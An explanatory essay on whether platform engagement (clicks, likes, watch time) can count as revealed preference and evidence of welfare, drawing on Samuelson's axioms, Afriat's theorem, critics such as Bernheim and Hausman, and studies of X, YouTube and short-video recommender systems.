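# Engagement as revealed preference in welfare economics

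## What does it mean to treat engagement as a revealed preference?

Welfare economics compares how well off people are under different policies or circumstances, usually using their choices as evidence. If a shopper takes pears when apples are available at the same price, an economist infers that the shopper prefers pears and counts pears as the better outcome for that shopper. A ranking inferred from choices is called a revealed preference, while a ranking that the person reports in a survey, rating or setting is called a stated preference.

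Online platforms reason about their users in a similar way. Their evidence is engagement, the behavior they record, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and session length. A company that shows people more of what they engage with, and holds that this serves them, is treating engagement as a revealed preference. It is also treating that preference as a guide to welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists usually measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, so they may see no need to argue for the step from preference to welfare.

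### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that picks, out of a very large stock of items, the few that a particular user will see, and puts them in order. The social network X has published the code of the one behind its "For You" feed. According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, a model reads the user's history of likes, replies, shares and so on. For each candidate post it then predicts the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. The system multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

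score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post have negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed after some adjustments, such as keeping one author from filling it.

In August 2026 X disclosed the weights as well. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In an example with invented probabilities, suppose the model has to rank two posts for one user. Post A is a holiday photograph and post B is a provocative remark about politics.

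| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| **Score** | | | **0.19** | | **0.31** |

The political remark ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 and changes nothing else, the photograph scores 0.15 and the remark 0.11, so the photograph ranks first. (The two posts tie when the weight is 2.) The user's predicted behavior is the same in both cases, so it does not rank the posts until the company decides how much a reply counts relative to a like.

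Companies revise these decisions often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed when Twitter (now X) first published its formula in 2023. A like was then worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP, a research center on social media at New York University. In August 2026 a like was still worth half a repost, but a reply was worth only five reposts. The change probably doesn't reflect a discovery that users had come to care less about replying. The numbers have since changed again. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, the commentator Mick puts a like at 0.708.

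JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, points out that the weights also correct for how common each action is. People copy links far less often than they tap "like", so a copied link needs a large multiplier for its tiny probability to make any difference to the sum. The ratio of 40 to 1 therefore does not mean that X considers a copied link forty times as good for the user as a like.

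### From star ratings to watch time

Earlier recommender systems relied more on asking users what they liked. In 2006 Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for software that could better predict how many stars its customers would give a film, and YouTube let viewers rate videos on a five-star scale until 2010. These ratings are stated preferences, and their weakness is that many viewers never leave any, whereas a site can record every user's clicks.

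YouTube's history shows how clicks can misrepresent what users want. In early 2011, the team in charge of its search and recommendations was training its software to maximize views, the number of times people started a video. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives an example from Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director responsible. A user searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a video whose thumbnail showed a punch, only to find a man in a living room talking about the fight. The user would leave and try another video. Each failed attempt added a view, so the system counted it as a success.

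On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in which videos it suggested. Daily views fell by about 20 percent in one day, while as many people visited the site as before. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. YouTube later made the same change to search and, in announcing it, reported "less clicking, more watching" there too. Clicks and watch time both recorded the same people's engagement on the same site, but they favored different videos.

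In a 2012 post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier" with what they have found. YouTube also said that longer viewing brings more revenue. Its target was the whole viewing session, so it judged a video by how much it added to the time a person went on to spend on YouTube, including on later videos.

Goodrow compared watch time to a camera shop's customer feedback when he spoke to WNYC Studios. A salesperson can recommend the model that most people buy, but would do better to know how much the buyers liked their cameras afterwards. Watch time was supposed to provide that second kind of information. The comparison makes watch time seem more informative than it is, because a viewer who keeps watching hasn't reported a judgment, as a customer who comes back to praise a camera has. Watch time's advantage over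 a click is that the viewer has by then seen some of the video.

### From behavior to preference, and from preference to welfare

Reasoning from engagement to welfare means first inferring what people prefer from what they do, then inferring what is good for them from what they prefer. *Understanding Online Choices, Preferences, and Welfare* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, distinguishes choices, preferences and welfare. In the paper's terms, clicking on an item or scrolling through a feed is a choice. Wanting to spend no more than three hours a day online is a preference, which nobody can observe directly. Welfare consists of the benefits and costs that result from a person's choices.

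Either step can fail while the other holds. The viewer who clicked on the picture of the punch wanted fight footage and may well have been better off for getting it, but the click was poor evidence of a wish to see the man in the living room. Ofcom gives a plainer case, in which a user picks an option at random because the service will not open otherwise. The user does make a choice, but it reveals nothing about which option they like. On X, a user may reply in anger to a post they would have been glad to miss, and Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study finding that the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

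The step from preference to welfare can also fail. Suppose someone seeks out videos about a useless remedy, watches them to the end and, if asked, would sincerely say that these are the videos they want. Their behavior tracks their preference very well, but the preference rests on a false belief about medicine, and satisfying it may damage their health. Measuring this viewer's preferences better would not help. This limits what YouTube's 2012 reform could achieve, because it repaired some of the link between behavior and preference but left the link between preference and welfare unchanged.

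A faulty inference from engagement can still reach a true conclusion. People sometimes benefit from videos they found by accident, but in such cases their engagement doesn't show that they benefited.

Economists took both steps long before there were feeds, and Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), sets out what they take for granted when they do. On this account standard welfare economics has three premises:

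1. Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
2. Coherent and stable preferences govern those judgments.
3. Preferences guide choices: "when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves."

Bernheim illustrates the premises with a policy that will cause a person called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether this makes Norma better off looks like a matter of opinion, but the premises allow an economist to ask a factual question instead, which is whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich. If she would, the policy makes her better off. A platform makes much the same substitution when it asks how long Norma will stay on a feed instead of whether the feed is good for her.

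To infer people's preferences from their behavior, an observer must assume that they have stable preferences that guide their choices. To infer their welfare from those preferences, the observer must also assume that people are good judges of their own lives and are choosing for their own benefit.

Bernheim argues that the findings of behavioral economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from the standard model, make the premise of coherent, stable preferences untenable. In his view, people often form a ranking only when a decision requires it, and the weight they give each consideration can change with the setting. He still treats choices as useful evidence, provided the chooser understood the options.

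Bernheim keeps the idea that people judge their own well-being best, but adds a qualification, which he explains with two closed boxes. Norma likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears. She picks the yellow box, which holds pears, over the red box, which holds apples, because she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. Her taste in fruit isn't mistaken, but she is wrong about which box leads to which fruit. Only judgments of that kind, about means, lose their authority when they rest on a misunderstanding.

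A video with a misleading thumbnail is also a closed box, since viewers click before they can see what they are choosing. That is why clicks were such a poor measure for YouTube. Watch time accumulates after viewers have opened the box. Yet Bernheim adds that if people ultimately want a state of mind, then every good is a means to it, and people can misjudge what a good will do for them even when they can see exactly what it is. Someone who watches one more video to unwind and goes to bed more agitated has made that kind of mistake.

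### Who holds the assumption, and the case for it

Technology companies seldom describe themselves as applying welfare economics, but *The capability approach and a critique of the design of digital spaces* (Ramachandran and Sgarro, 2025) argues that they equate welfare with the satisfaction of revealed preferences. A shorter essay, *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025), spells out the unstated logic with YouTube as its example. On this logic, time spent watching is time the user wants to spend watching, and what she wants is what is best for her, so YouTube maximizes that time. Sgarro and Ramachandran call this logic convenient because it makes what is good for the user coincide with what is good for the business.

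These critics may oversimplify the companies' views, but the companies' own statements support much of their account. YouTube wrote that more watching signals happier viewers, and Goodrow defended watch time as a "better estimate of the value they were getting". X explains its negative weights by saying that they push down "content the user would likely dislike". These statements support the claim that engagement is evidence that people are getting something they value, but not the stronger claim that being well off consists in getting what one's behavior reveals, which is what "equate" suggests. The difference matters because evidence can be good in one setting and poor in another, and a company that regards watch time as evidence has a reason to replace it when something better comes along, as YouTube had done when it replaced views with watch time.

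The assumption is also common outside technology companies. An Ofcom paper notes that inferring value from choices underlies much of the welfare economics that Ofcom, other regulators and government departments use to appraise policies. In the standard analysis of demand, a consumer who takes one more unit of a service benefits from it, so another half hour online counts as a gain. The paper, which does not necessarily represent Ofcom's settled position, warns that this may not hold on platforms, where the company arranges the options and some users say they stay longer than they want to.

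The case for the assumption is still serious, partly because data on behavior is plentiful. In 2012 people watched over four billion hours of YouTube a month, and each hour left data about a particular person and a particular video, even if that person would never answer a survey.

People also give something up when they act. Ofcom gives this as the main reason economists have trusted choices over statements. A careless answer to a hypothetical question has almost no consequences for the respondent, so an analyst who wants to know which brand people prefer does better to look at sales. Similarly, someone who watches for forty minutes loses time they could have spent on something else. The argument is stronger for watch time than for likes, which take a single tap, and it weakens wherever people spend their time without noticing.

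The strongest moral argument for following behavior is that it spares a company from deciding what is good for people. Few users would want a platform's staff to decide that opera is worth an evening and prank videos are not. Bernheim defends deferring to individuals on the grounds that their lives are their own and only they have direct access to how those lives feel. Anyone who proposes an alternative to engagement has to say whose judgment will replace the user's. Ramachandran and Sgarro propose economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which assesses what people are able to do and be, and has the people concerned deliberate together about which of these abilities matter. That procedure would be hard to run for a feed that has to be ready in a fraction of a second.

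Still, engagement is a less neutral measure than this argument implies. In the example of the photograph and the political remark, the company had to choose whether to give replies a weight of 5 or 1, and its choice determined which post the user saw first.

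## What did Samuelson's theory show, and what data does it need?

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained people's purchases by supposing that people maximize utility, a word that originally meant an amount of satisfaction. Nobody could measure that amount. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson recalled that some economists, when asked what utility was, answered circularly that people must have maximized their satisfaction or they would have behaved differently. He observed that this answer amounts to "people do what they do" once the word "utility" is removed.

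Samuelson wanted a theory that evidence could refute, stated in terms of prices and quantities, which anyone can record. He asked what pattern a shopper's purchases would have to follow if the shopper was making the best use of a limited income. The theory needed only to rank positions as better or worse, not to measure how much better. Wong notes in *New theory* that later that year Samuelson called the result a "new postulational base" for the theory of consumer behavior. One of its postulates was a consistency condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP).

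### The weak axiom

WARP compares two purchases. If a person buys x when a different y is affordable, that person never buys y when x is affordable. Here x and y are whole baskets of goods, so (2, 4) can stand for two apples and four pears. Suppose someone with 10 to spend each week makes these purchases:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Basket bought |
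|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

In week 1 the person buys the basket with more pears, although the one with more apples is cheaper. In week 2 they buy the basket with more apples, although the one with more pears is now cheaper. Each basket is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom.

In week 1, the person could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on two more apples, giving (6, 2). They chose (2, 4) instead, so (2, 4) must be at least as good for them as (6, 2). If more fruit is better, (6, 2) is better than (4, 2), so (2, 4) is also better than (4, 2). By the same reasoning, week 2 implies that (4, 2) is better than (2, 4), which contradicts the ranking from week 1.

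The same purchases would be consistent if the person had faced different alternatives in week 2. With week 1's prices and a budget of only 8, they could buy (4, 2), which costs exactly 8, but not the other basket, which costs 10. Choosing (4, 2) would then reveal nothing about how the two baskets compare. An observer who recorded the purchases without the prices and budgets couldn't tell the consistent shopper from the inconsistent one.

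Samuelson's 1948 paper, *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*, showed how to recover a person's preferences between two goods from their purchases, which a consistency test alone doesn't do. The method traces the person's indifference curves, each of which joins baskets they like equally well. The prices at which they buy a basket indicate how much of one good they would give up for a little more of the other, which is the slope of the curve at that point. By observing purchases at many different prices, an economist can join short segments with these slopes to get closer and closer to the curve.

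### Why pairs of choices are not enough

With three or more goods, a shopper can pass every pairwise check and still have no coherent ranking. Suppose the shopper spends 7 each week on apples, pears and plums. Basket A is (1, 2, 0), basket B is (0, 1, 2) and basket C is (2, 0, 1).

| | Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Basket bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | A |
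| Week 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | B |
| Week 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | C |

The shopper chooses A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and C when A is affordable. No pair of weeks violates WARP, because the reverse comparison always involves a basket that costs 8. Yet together, the three choices rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Samuelson suspected that banning such circles of any length would guarantee a coherent ranking, but he couldn't prove it and left the conjecture out of the published work. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His condition, the strong axiom, rules out every chain of revealed preferences among different baskets that leads back to the basket it started from.

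The strong axiom is a little too strict for someone who likes two baskets equally and buys one this week and the other the next. The generalized axiom, or GARP, allows for such ties. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it for any chain of purchases in which each basket cost at least as much as the next one did at the same prices. When the person bought the last basket, the first must not have been strictly cheaper. The fruit baskets A, B and C fail this test. With only two goods, pairwise checks are enough if they also allow for ties, which is why Samuelson's early theory worked in that case.

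In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits it. A function fits if it gives each chosen basket at least as high a value as every other basket the person could have afforded. A well-behaved function is continuous, rises with the quantity of goods, and is concave, which means roughly that extra goods never add value at an increasing rate.

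The theorem also gives economists a practical test. They look for a number u for each purchase, representing its utility, and a positive number λ, representing the value of a little more money at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices]

In the inconsistent fruit example, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, so no numbers can satisfy both inequalities. In the corrected example, the bracket is −2 in one direction and +2 in the other, and both inequalities hold if u is 2 for week 1 and 0 for week 2, with both λs equal to 1. A utility function that counts one point for an apple and two for a pear fits these purchases. So do others, including some that make each purchase the single best basket the person could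 afford. According to Encyclopedia.pub, finite data can satisfy the axioms without fully determining the ranking.

A single inconsistent choice can violate GARP, so Afriat later proposed measuring how badly someone fails by how much money the inconsistency wastes. In the first fruit example, the person spent 10 in week 1, although 8 would have bought a basket that, judging by week 2, they liked at least as well, so their efficiency is 80 percent. A shopper at 99 percent is close enough to the theory for many purposes.

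Afriat's result assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any set of purchases could come from someone who is indifferent between everything, and the theory is as empty as the one Samuelson wanted to replace. The result also assumes that people can buy goods in any quantity. Suppose a shopper with 3 to spend can buy only whole fruit. They buy an apple for 3 when a pear costs 2, and later buy a pear for 3 when an apple costs 2. This violates GARP, but it makes sense if they like the two fruits equally and have no use for the change. If the change could buy something else they value, the choices would be inconsistent.

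### Choosing from a menu

Many choices involve no prices, as when a diner picks a dish or a committee picks a candidate. Economists describe such behavior with a choice function, which assigns to each menu of options the one that the chooser would take. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the condition that replaces WARP here: an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. A diner who picks fish from fish, pasta and steak must also pick fish when the restaurant has run out of steak. The condition is old and has several names, as Tyson records in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005), including contraction consistency and Sen's term, property α.

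If a person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, they obey this rule exactly when they choose by a fixed ranking. To construct the ranking from their choices, we can rank first the option they choose from the full menu, second the option they choose once the first is removed, and so on. The highest-ranked option in any smaller menu was already chosen from a menu containing all the others, so by the rule the person chooses it here too.

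Observing every possible menu is demanding, since ten options make 1,023 menus. When some are missing, the rule can hold only because nobody observed the choice that would have broken it. Suppose the diner takes fish over pasta, pasta over steak, and steak over fish, but never faces all three dishes at once. These choices don't break the rule, because none of the menus contains another, but any choice from the full menu would. An observer with an incomplete set of menus therefore has to look for circles, as with fruit baskets. Marcel Richter showed in 1966 that ruling out circles is sufficient for options of any kind.

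Sen argued that a sensible person can break the rule because the menu itself gives them a reason to choose differently. But an observer can't infer a single ranking from choices that break it. Rubinstein and Salant add that the order of the questions then affects what the person chooses. Suppose someone picks fish when offered fish, pasta and steak, but pasta when offered only fish and pasta. If a waiter first asks whether they want steak and, when they decline, offers the other two, they end up with pasta.

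### The data the theory needs

An economist who wants to apply these results needs to know several things about each choice, and a record of what the person took is only one of them:

- The menu. Choosing x says nothing about y unless y was available.
- The prices, incomes or other limits that determine what the person could have had. In the fruit example, changing one budget turned a contradiction into consistent behavior.
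- How the chooser understood the options. The observer's description of them has to match the chooser's.
- Repeated choices from overlapping menus. A single choice can't conflict with anything, and neither can two choices from menus with no options in common.
- Stable tastes. Someone who has gone off pears between week 1 and week 2 produces the same data as someone who is inconsistent.

The third requirement is easy to overlook because a violation may leave no trace in the data. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a person who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A without reading either file, because they always take the one on top. An observer concludes that the person prefers A. If the files always arrive in alphabetical order, the person's choices will look perfectly consistent, and the observer will keep mistaking this habit for a preference.

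A supermarket's till records and price lists come fairly close to meeting the requirements about prices and repeated choices. It is less clear whether a platform's logs meet any of the requirements, because clicks don't necessarily show what the user noticed or understood.

### From consistency to welfare

If the data are perfect and the person passes every test, Afriat's theorem shows that they behave as if they were maximizing some function, but not that this function measures how well their life goes.

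Samuelson was careful about "as if" when he discussed physics. Physicists find it useful to describe a falling apple as following a path that minimizes a certain mathematical quantity, but nobody supposes that the apple is deliberating or that the fall is good for it. Rubinstein and Salant make the same point about people with an extreme case. Someone has a clear idea of what would make them happy but, because of a mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that makes them least happy. Their choices fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of their ranking by happiness, so an economist who used it to measure their welfare would get every comparison wrong.

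The welfare claim has nonetheless accompanied the theory from the start. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. If people can still afford what they used to buy but now buy something else, they prefer the new basket. To conclude that they are better off, an economist must also assume that getting what they prefer makes them better off, which none of the theorems shows.

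Economists can add the claim in two ways. The first is to treat choice as evidence of welfare, because people are usually good judges of their own lives. They may judge well when buying groceries but not when gambling, and other evidence can count against what their choices suggest.

On the other reading, choice defines welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer (2008), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend this as standard practice in economics. They were responding to the proposal that economists should use psychology and brain science to find people's "true utility", meaning what makes them happy, instead of the utility that governs their choices. They argue that in standard economics welfare is "synonymous with choice behavior", so an option is better for someone if and only if that person would choose it given the opportunity.

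Their main argument is that a new theory based on brain scans or reports of feelings matters to economics only if it predicts different choices from the old theory, in which case data on choices can test it. This is a good argument about theories meant to predict behavior. But Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that even for those theories, it arbitrarily treats some facts about how people process information as irrelevant but not others.

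This argument is much weaker when applied to welfare. Suppose someone always picks what makes them least happy. The theory that they are pursuing their own good and the theory that they are ruining their life may predict exactly the same choices. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what they will buy, but anyone deciding whether to help them needs to know which theory is true.

Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, raises another problem for defining welfare by choice alone. Suppose a sealed box selects x from the menu {x, y}. Under that definition, the box has made itself better off. If someone then opened the box and found a machine, most economists would withdraw the conclusion. Schipper shows that they couldn't do so on the basis of choices alone, because someone could build a machine to reproduce any pattern of choices from a finite set of options.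 Economists who count only humans in their welfare analysis are therefore already relying on evidence other than choice.

Some preferences never appear in a choice. Suppose two friends use messaging app B but would both rather be on app A together. Neither wants to move alone, because an app without the other person is useless. Each keeps choosing B, and no decision that either can make alone reveals their preference for being on A together. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game with this structure to show that even the modest judgment that everyone would be better off under another arrangement can depend on preferences that nobody's choices reveal.

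Defining welfare as choice also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use that definition to defend engagement. If the option a user picks is better for them by definition, a company that reports more watching hasn't shown that its users are better off in any sense that could reassure someone worried about them.

### Choices and beliefs

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, objects that choices don't even reveal preferences unless the observer knows what the chooser believes. His example in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) is Romeo, who kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. She is alive, so a life with her was available. A theorist who looked only at the options and the choice would conclude that Romeo preferred death to life with Juliet.

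Preferences and beliefs jointly produce a choice, but an observer sees only the choice. When Bernheim's Norma picks the yellow box of pears, she might like pears best and know what is inside, or she might like bananas best and misremember what the box holds. Seeing her make the same choice ten more times wouldn't show which explanation is right unless her beliefs changed.

One response is to describe the options as the chooser sees them. Romeo then chooses death over life without Juliet, and Norma chooses what she takes to be a box of bananas. This is sensible, but it means choices alone are not enough, since an observer must also find out what Romeo and Norma believe. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thinks its defenders rightly wanted economic theories to be testable, but mistook that requirement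 for a ban on mentioning anything in people's minds.

Not everyone has accepted this. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, argues that economists can reasonably use "preference" as shorthand for describing what people choose, without accepting the more dubious doctrines that often accompany the idea. Several other philosophers have defended related views, while Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against the revival of revealed preference theory. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still maintains that the theory is "completely untenable" and that a preference is a person's overall comparison of the alternatives, taking into account everything that matters to them.

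The dispute is partly about what "prefers" means, but the meaning affects what an observer can conclude about welfare. If "Norma prefers the yellow box" only means "Norma picks the yellow box", then it is true despite her false belief, but it gives no reason to think the yellow box is better for her.

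## Are clicks and watch time choices in the theory's sense?

The shopper in Samuelson's theory faces known prices and spends a known budget. Someone scrolling through a feed sees no prices, and the company that records their behavior also decides what they see. What that behavior reveals about their preferences depends on how much the company's records show about the alternatives they had.

### What was on the menu?

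A Netflix subscriber in the United States can play any of about 7,000 titles, so someone who plays a cooking show has nominally chosen it over thousands of alternatives. But *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix viewing, reports that most users who pick from the recommendations pick from the first five titles in the first five rows.

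Researchers call the part of the menu that a chooser notices the consideration set. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who reads only the first page of search results and picks y, the best item on it. She would have liked x more, but x was on the second page. Under the standard theory, her choice of y when x was available reveals that she prefers y to x. But she never compared them, so her choice reveals nothing about how she ranks them.

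An analyst who knows nothing about what people notice can reconcile any choice with any preference by supposing that the person overlooked everything else. Consistent behavior doesn't solve this problem because, as Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, someone whose choices satisfy WARP may have considered every option and picked the best, or may have noticed only what they picked.

The economists recover some information by assuming that removing an option a person hasn't noticed leaves their consideration set unchanged. Suppose a user picks x, but picks something else when y is removed. Removing an unnoticed option couldn't have had that effect, so the user must have noticed y and preferred x to it.

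Their supermarket example shows how much difference this can make. A customer looks only at the first aisle, which holds two products. She likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The store always puts y and z in the first aisle if it has them. It never puts x and y together, because their boxes are too big, and it adds t only if there is room left.

| In stock | In the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
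| x, y | y | y |
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

A shopper can prefer x to y even if she never buys x when y is in stock. If she buys z from the full stock but switches to x when y is removed, she must have noticed y and preferred z to it. If removing z as well changes her purchase from x to t, she preferred x to z. She therefore prefers x to y.

To apply this method to a feed, a company would have to remove one item at a time and leave everything else unchanged. Companies can run such experiments, but their ordinary logs may not even contain the menu. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app using records from the first half of 2026. The audit separates users' declared interests, the articles the system recommended and the articles users opened.

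For 11,440 clicks, Park could check the list of recommendations the system had prepared for that user that day. Only 11.3 percent of the clicked articles were on it. Lists of the same length drawn from everything recommended to any user that day would have contained about 9.1 percent. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, especially its headline sections. An analyst who treated the recommendation list as the menu would have the wrong menu for almost nine clicks in ten. Even the matches are uncertain, because the records don't show whether the user saw the recommendation before clicking.

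Clicks also differed from what users said they wanted. The category a person clicked most was among their declared interests for 77 percent of users, only 15 points higher than the 62 percent Park found after shuffling the declared interests among users. Users may have wanted narrower news than the app offered. Their clicks were more concentrated in a few categories than its recommendations, even when Park compared equal numbers of each, although that comparison removed much of the gap in variety. These figures come from one app and may not hold elsewhere.

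### What does a click select?

A headline works like one of Norma's closed boxes, so a click on it is evidence of what the reader expected to find. Suppose a reader has time for one article. She correctly expects a plainly titled report on bus routes to be worth 3 to her. Another headline promises a shocking decision by the council, and she expects that article to be worth 5, though it is worth 1. She clicks on the second headline, but wouldn't have if she had known what the article contained. If an editor swapped the headlines, she would click on the other article, although neither article had changed.

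Experience corrects some of these mistakes. A reader who has been misled by a site's headlines several times may stop clicking on them, so clicks on a familiar source are better evidence than clicks on a new one. Films and series are harder to judge in advance. Economists call them experience goods because, even after a careful search, people learn how much they like one only by watching it.

Short-video apps largely do without this kind of click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) notes that videos on these apps start playing automatically, which makes the click rate a misleading measure of satisfaction. Instead, users decide when to swipe away. When they decide, they have seen part of the current video but nothing of the next one, so they know little about the alternative. They may leave a good video because they expect a better one,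 or stay with a dull one after several that were worse. Watch time therefore depends partly on what else has been in the feed.

### Time as the price

People pay for most online content with their time. In 2006 the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used this fact to value the internet, reasoning that an hour online is an hour that a person can't spend on anything else. The same reasoning applies to a single minute. Let v be the value to the user of one more minute of watching, and w the value of the best other use of that minute. If the user keeps watching, then

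v ≥ w

This inference requires that the user is actually making a decision, knows roughly what the minute will bring, and is free to stop.

Goolsbee and Klenow used wages to estimate what people give up when they spend time online. A platform's log contains the minutes but not the value of the user's time, which varies from hour to hour. Someone who watches ten minutes of videos in a dentist's waiting room may give up almost nothing, while someone who watches for ten minutes the night before an exam may give up a great deal. Counting both simply as ten minutes is like recording how much fruit a shopper bought but not the prices.

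Even when the condition holds, it shows only that watching was better than the alternative. A lonely person with nothing else to do may watch for hours even though each minute is worth little to them, because the next best use of that time is worth even less.

Autoplay weakens the condition further. Suppose the choice is whether to watch another five-minute video, so v and w now refer to five minutes, and starting or stopping a video takes a small effort, s.

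- If the user has to start the video, they watch only when v − s is at least w. Watching then reveals that v is at least w + s.
- If the video starts by itself, they stop only when w − s is greater than v. Watching then reveals only that v is at least w − s.

If the next best use of a user's time is worth 10 to them, and starting or stopping a video takes effort equivalent to 2, then watching without autoplay reveals that the video is worth at least 12 to them. With autoplay, watching reveals only that it is worth at least 8, so the video may be worth less to the user than what they gave up.

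If the user has fallen asleep, the extra minutes are not evidence about v. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyzes viewing records and finds that some views lasted longer than the video. In those cases, the user may have loved the video and replayed it, or may have put the phone down. A user who is awake may also keep watching on an impulse they would rather resist.

### Correcting for length

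Watch time also depends on a video's length. If a viewer finishes a 15-second clip but gives up on a five-minute video after one minute, the five-minute video still gets four times as much watch time.

Dividing watch time by the video's length reverses the result, because the viewer finished 100 percent of the clip and 20 percent of the longer video. But this measure favors short videos. A viewer may finish a mediocre clip because it ends before they decide to leave, and watch only four minutes of an excellent five-minute video because they have to go. The clip then scores 100 percent and the better video 80 percent.

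*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, scores each view by the share of other views of the same video that lasted no longer. A one-minute view of the five-minute video scores 0.3 if it lasted at least as long as 30 percent of that video's other views. A 15-second view of the clip scores 0.8 if it lasted at least as long as 80 percent of the clip's other views and the remaining 20 percent ran longer because of replays. Because some people watch everything for longer, the method also compares each view with the same user's views of videos of similar length. It can then combine the two scores.

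On public data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, this method predicted watch time with about 16 percent less average error than a model trained directly on raw watch time. But predicting watch time better doesn't show that the corrected score is closer to what users prefer.

The comparison within a video also discards information about whether people generally liked the video, because its scores average one-half for every video. The scores can show only which viewers stayed longer than others. The comparison within a user's own history avoids this problem, since a video that many people like can score above average for each of them.

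In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Google researchers Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) describe a model for YouTube Shorts, the company's short-video feed, that corrects for more than video length. One part predicts reactions such as likes, skips and watch time from the video's length, the user's habits and the circumstances of the session. Another part uses everything known about the user and the video to explain what the first part can't, and the ranking relies on this remainder.

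The part of the model that used only length, habits and circumstances predicted likes better than the other part did, and the two together predicted them much better than either alone. This suggests that a like depends heavily on whether the person habitually taps "like". The model is also designed to separate how strongly people respond from whether their response is positive, since an angry viewer can be as active as a delighted one.

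In a 14-day experiment, the new model raised what Google calls its primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67 percent. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model measures preference better. That inference depends on how well the metric tracks enjoyment. In any case, correcting for length and habits doesn't reveal what else the viewer could have done with the time.

### Clicking to train the algorithm

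Users often know that their behavior affects what they will see later. Suppose someone values watching a cat video now at 2, but expects that watching it will bring five more, each worth 1 less to her than whatever it replaces. Watching would leave her worse off by 3 overall, so she scrolls past a video she likes.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and analyzed the behavior of 657 participants, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. The researchers told some participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time,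 and gave the rest no such information.

The player actually chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so differences in the music can't explain differences in behavior. Participants who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who thought it tracked their listening time. Those who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which makes it less likely that participants were merely doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behavior on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many of them.

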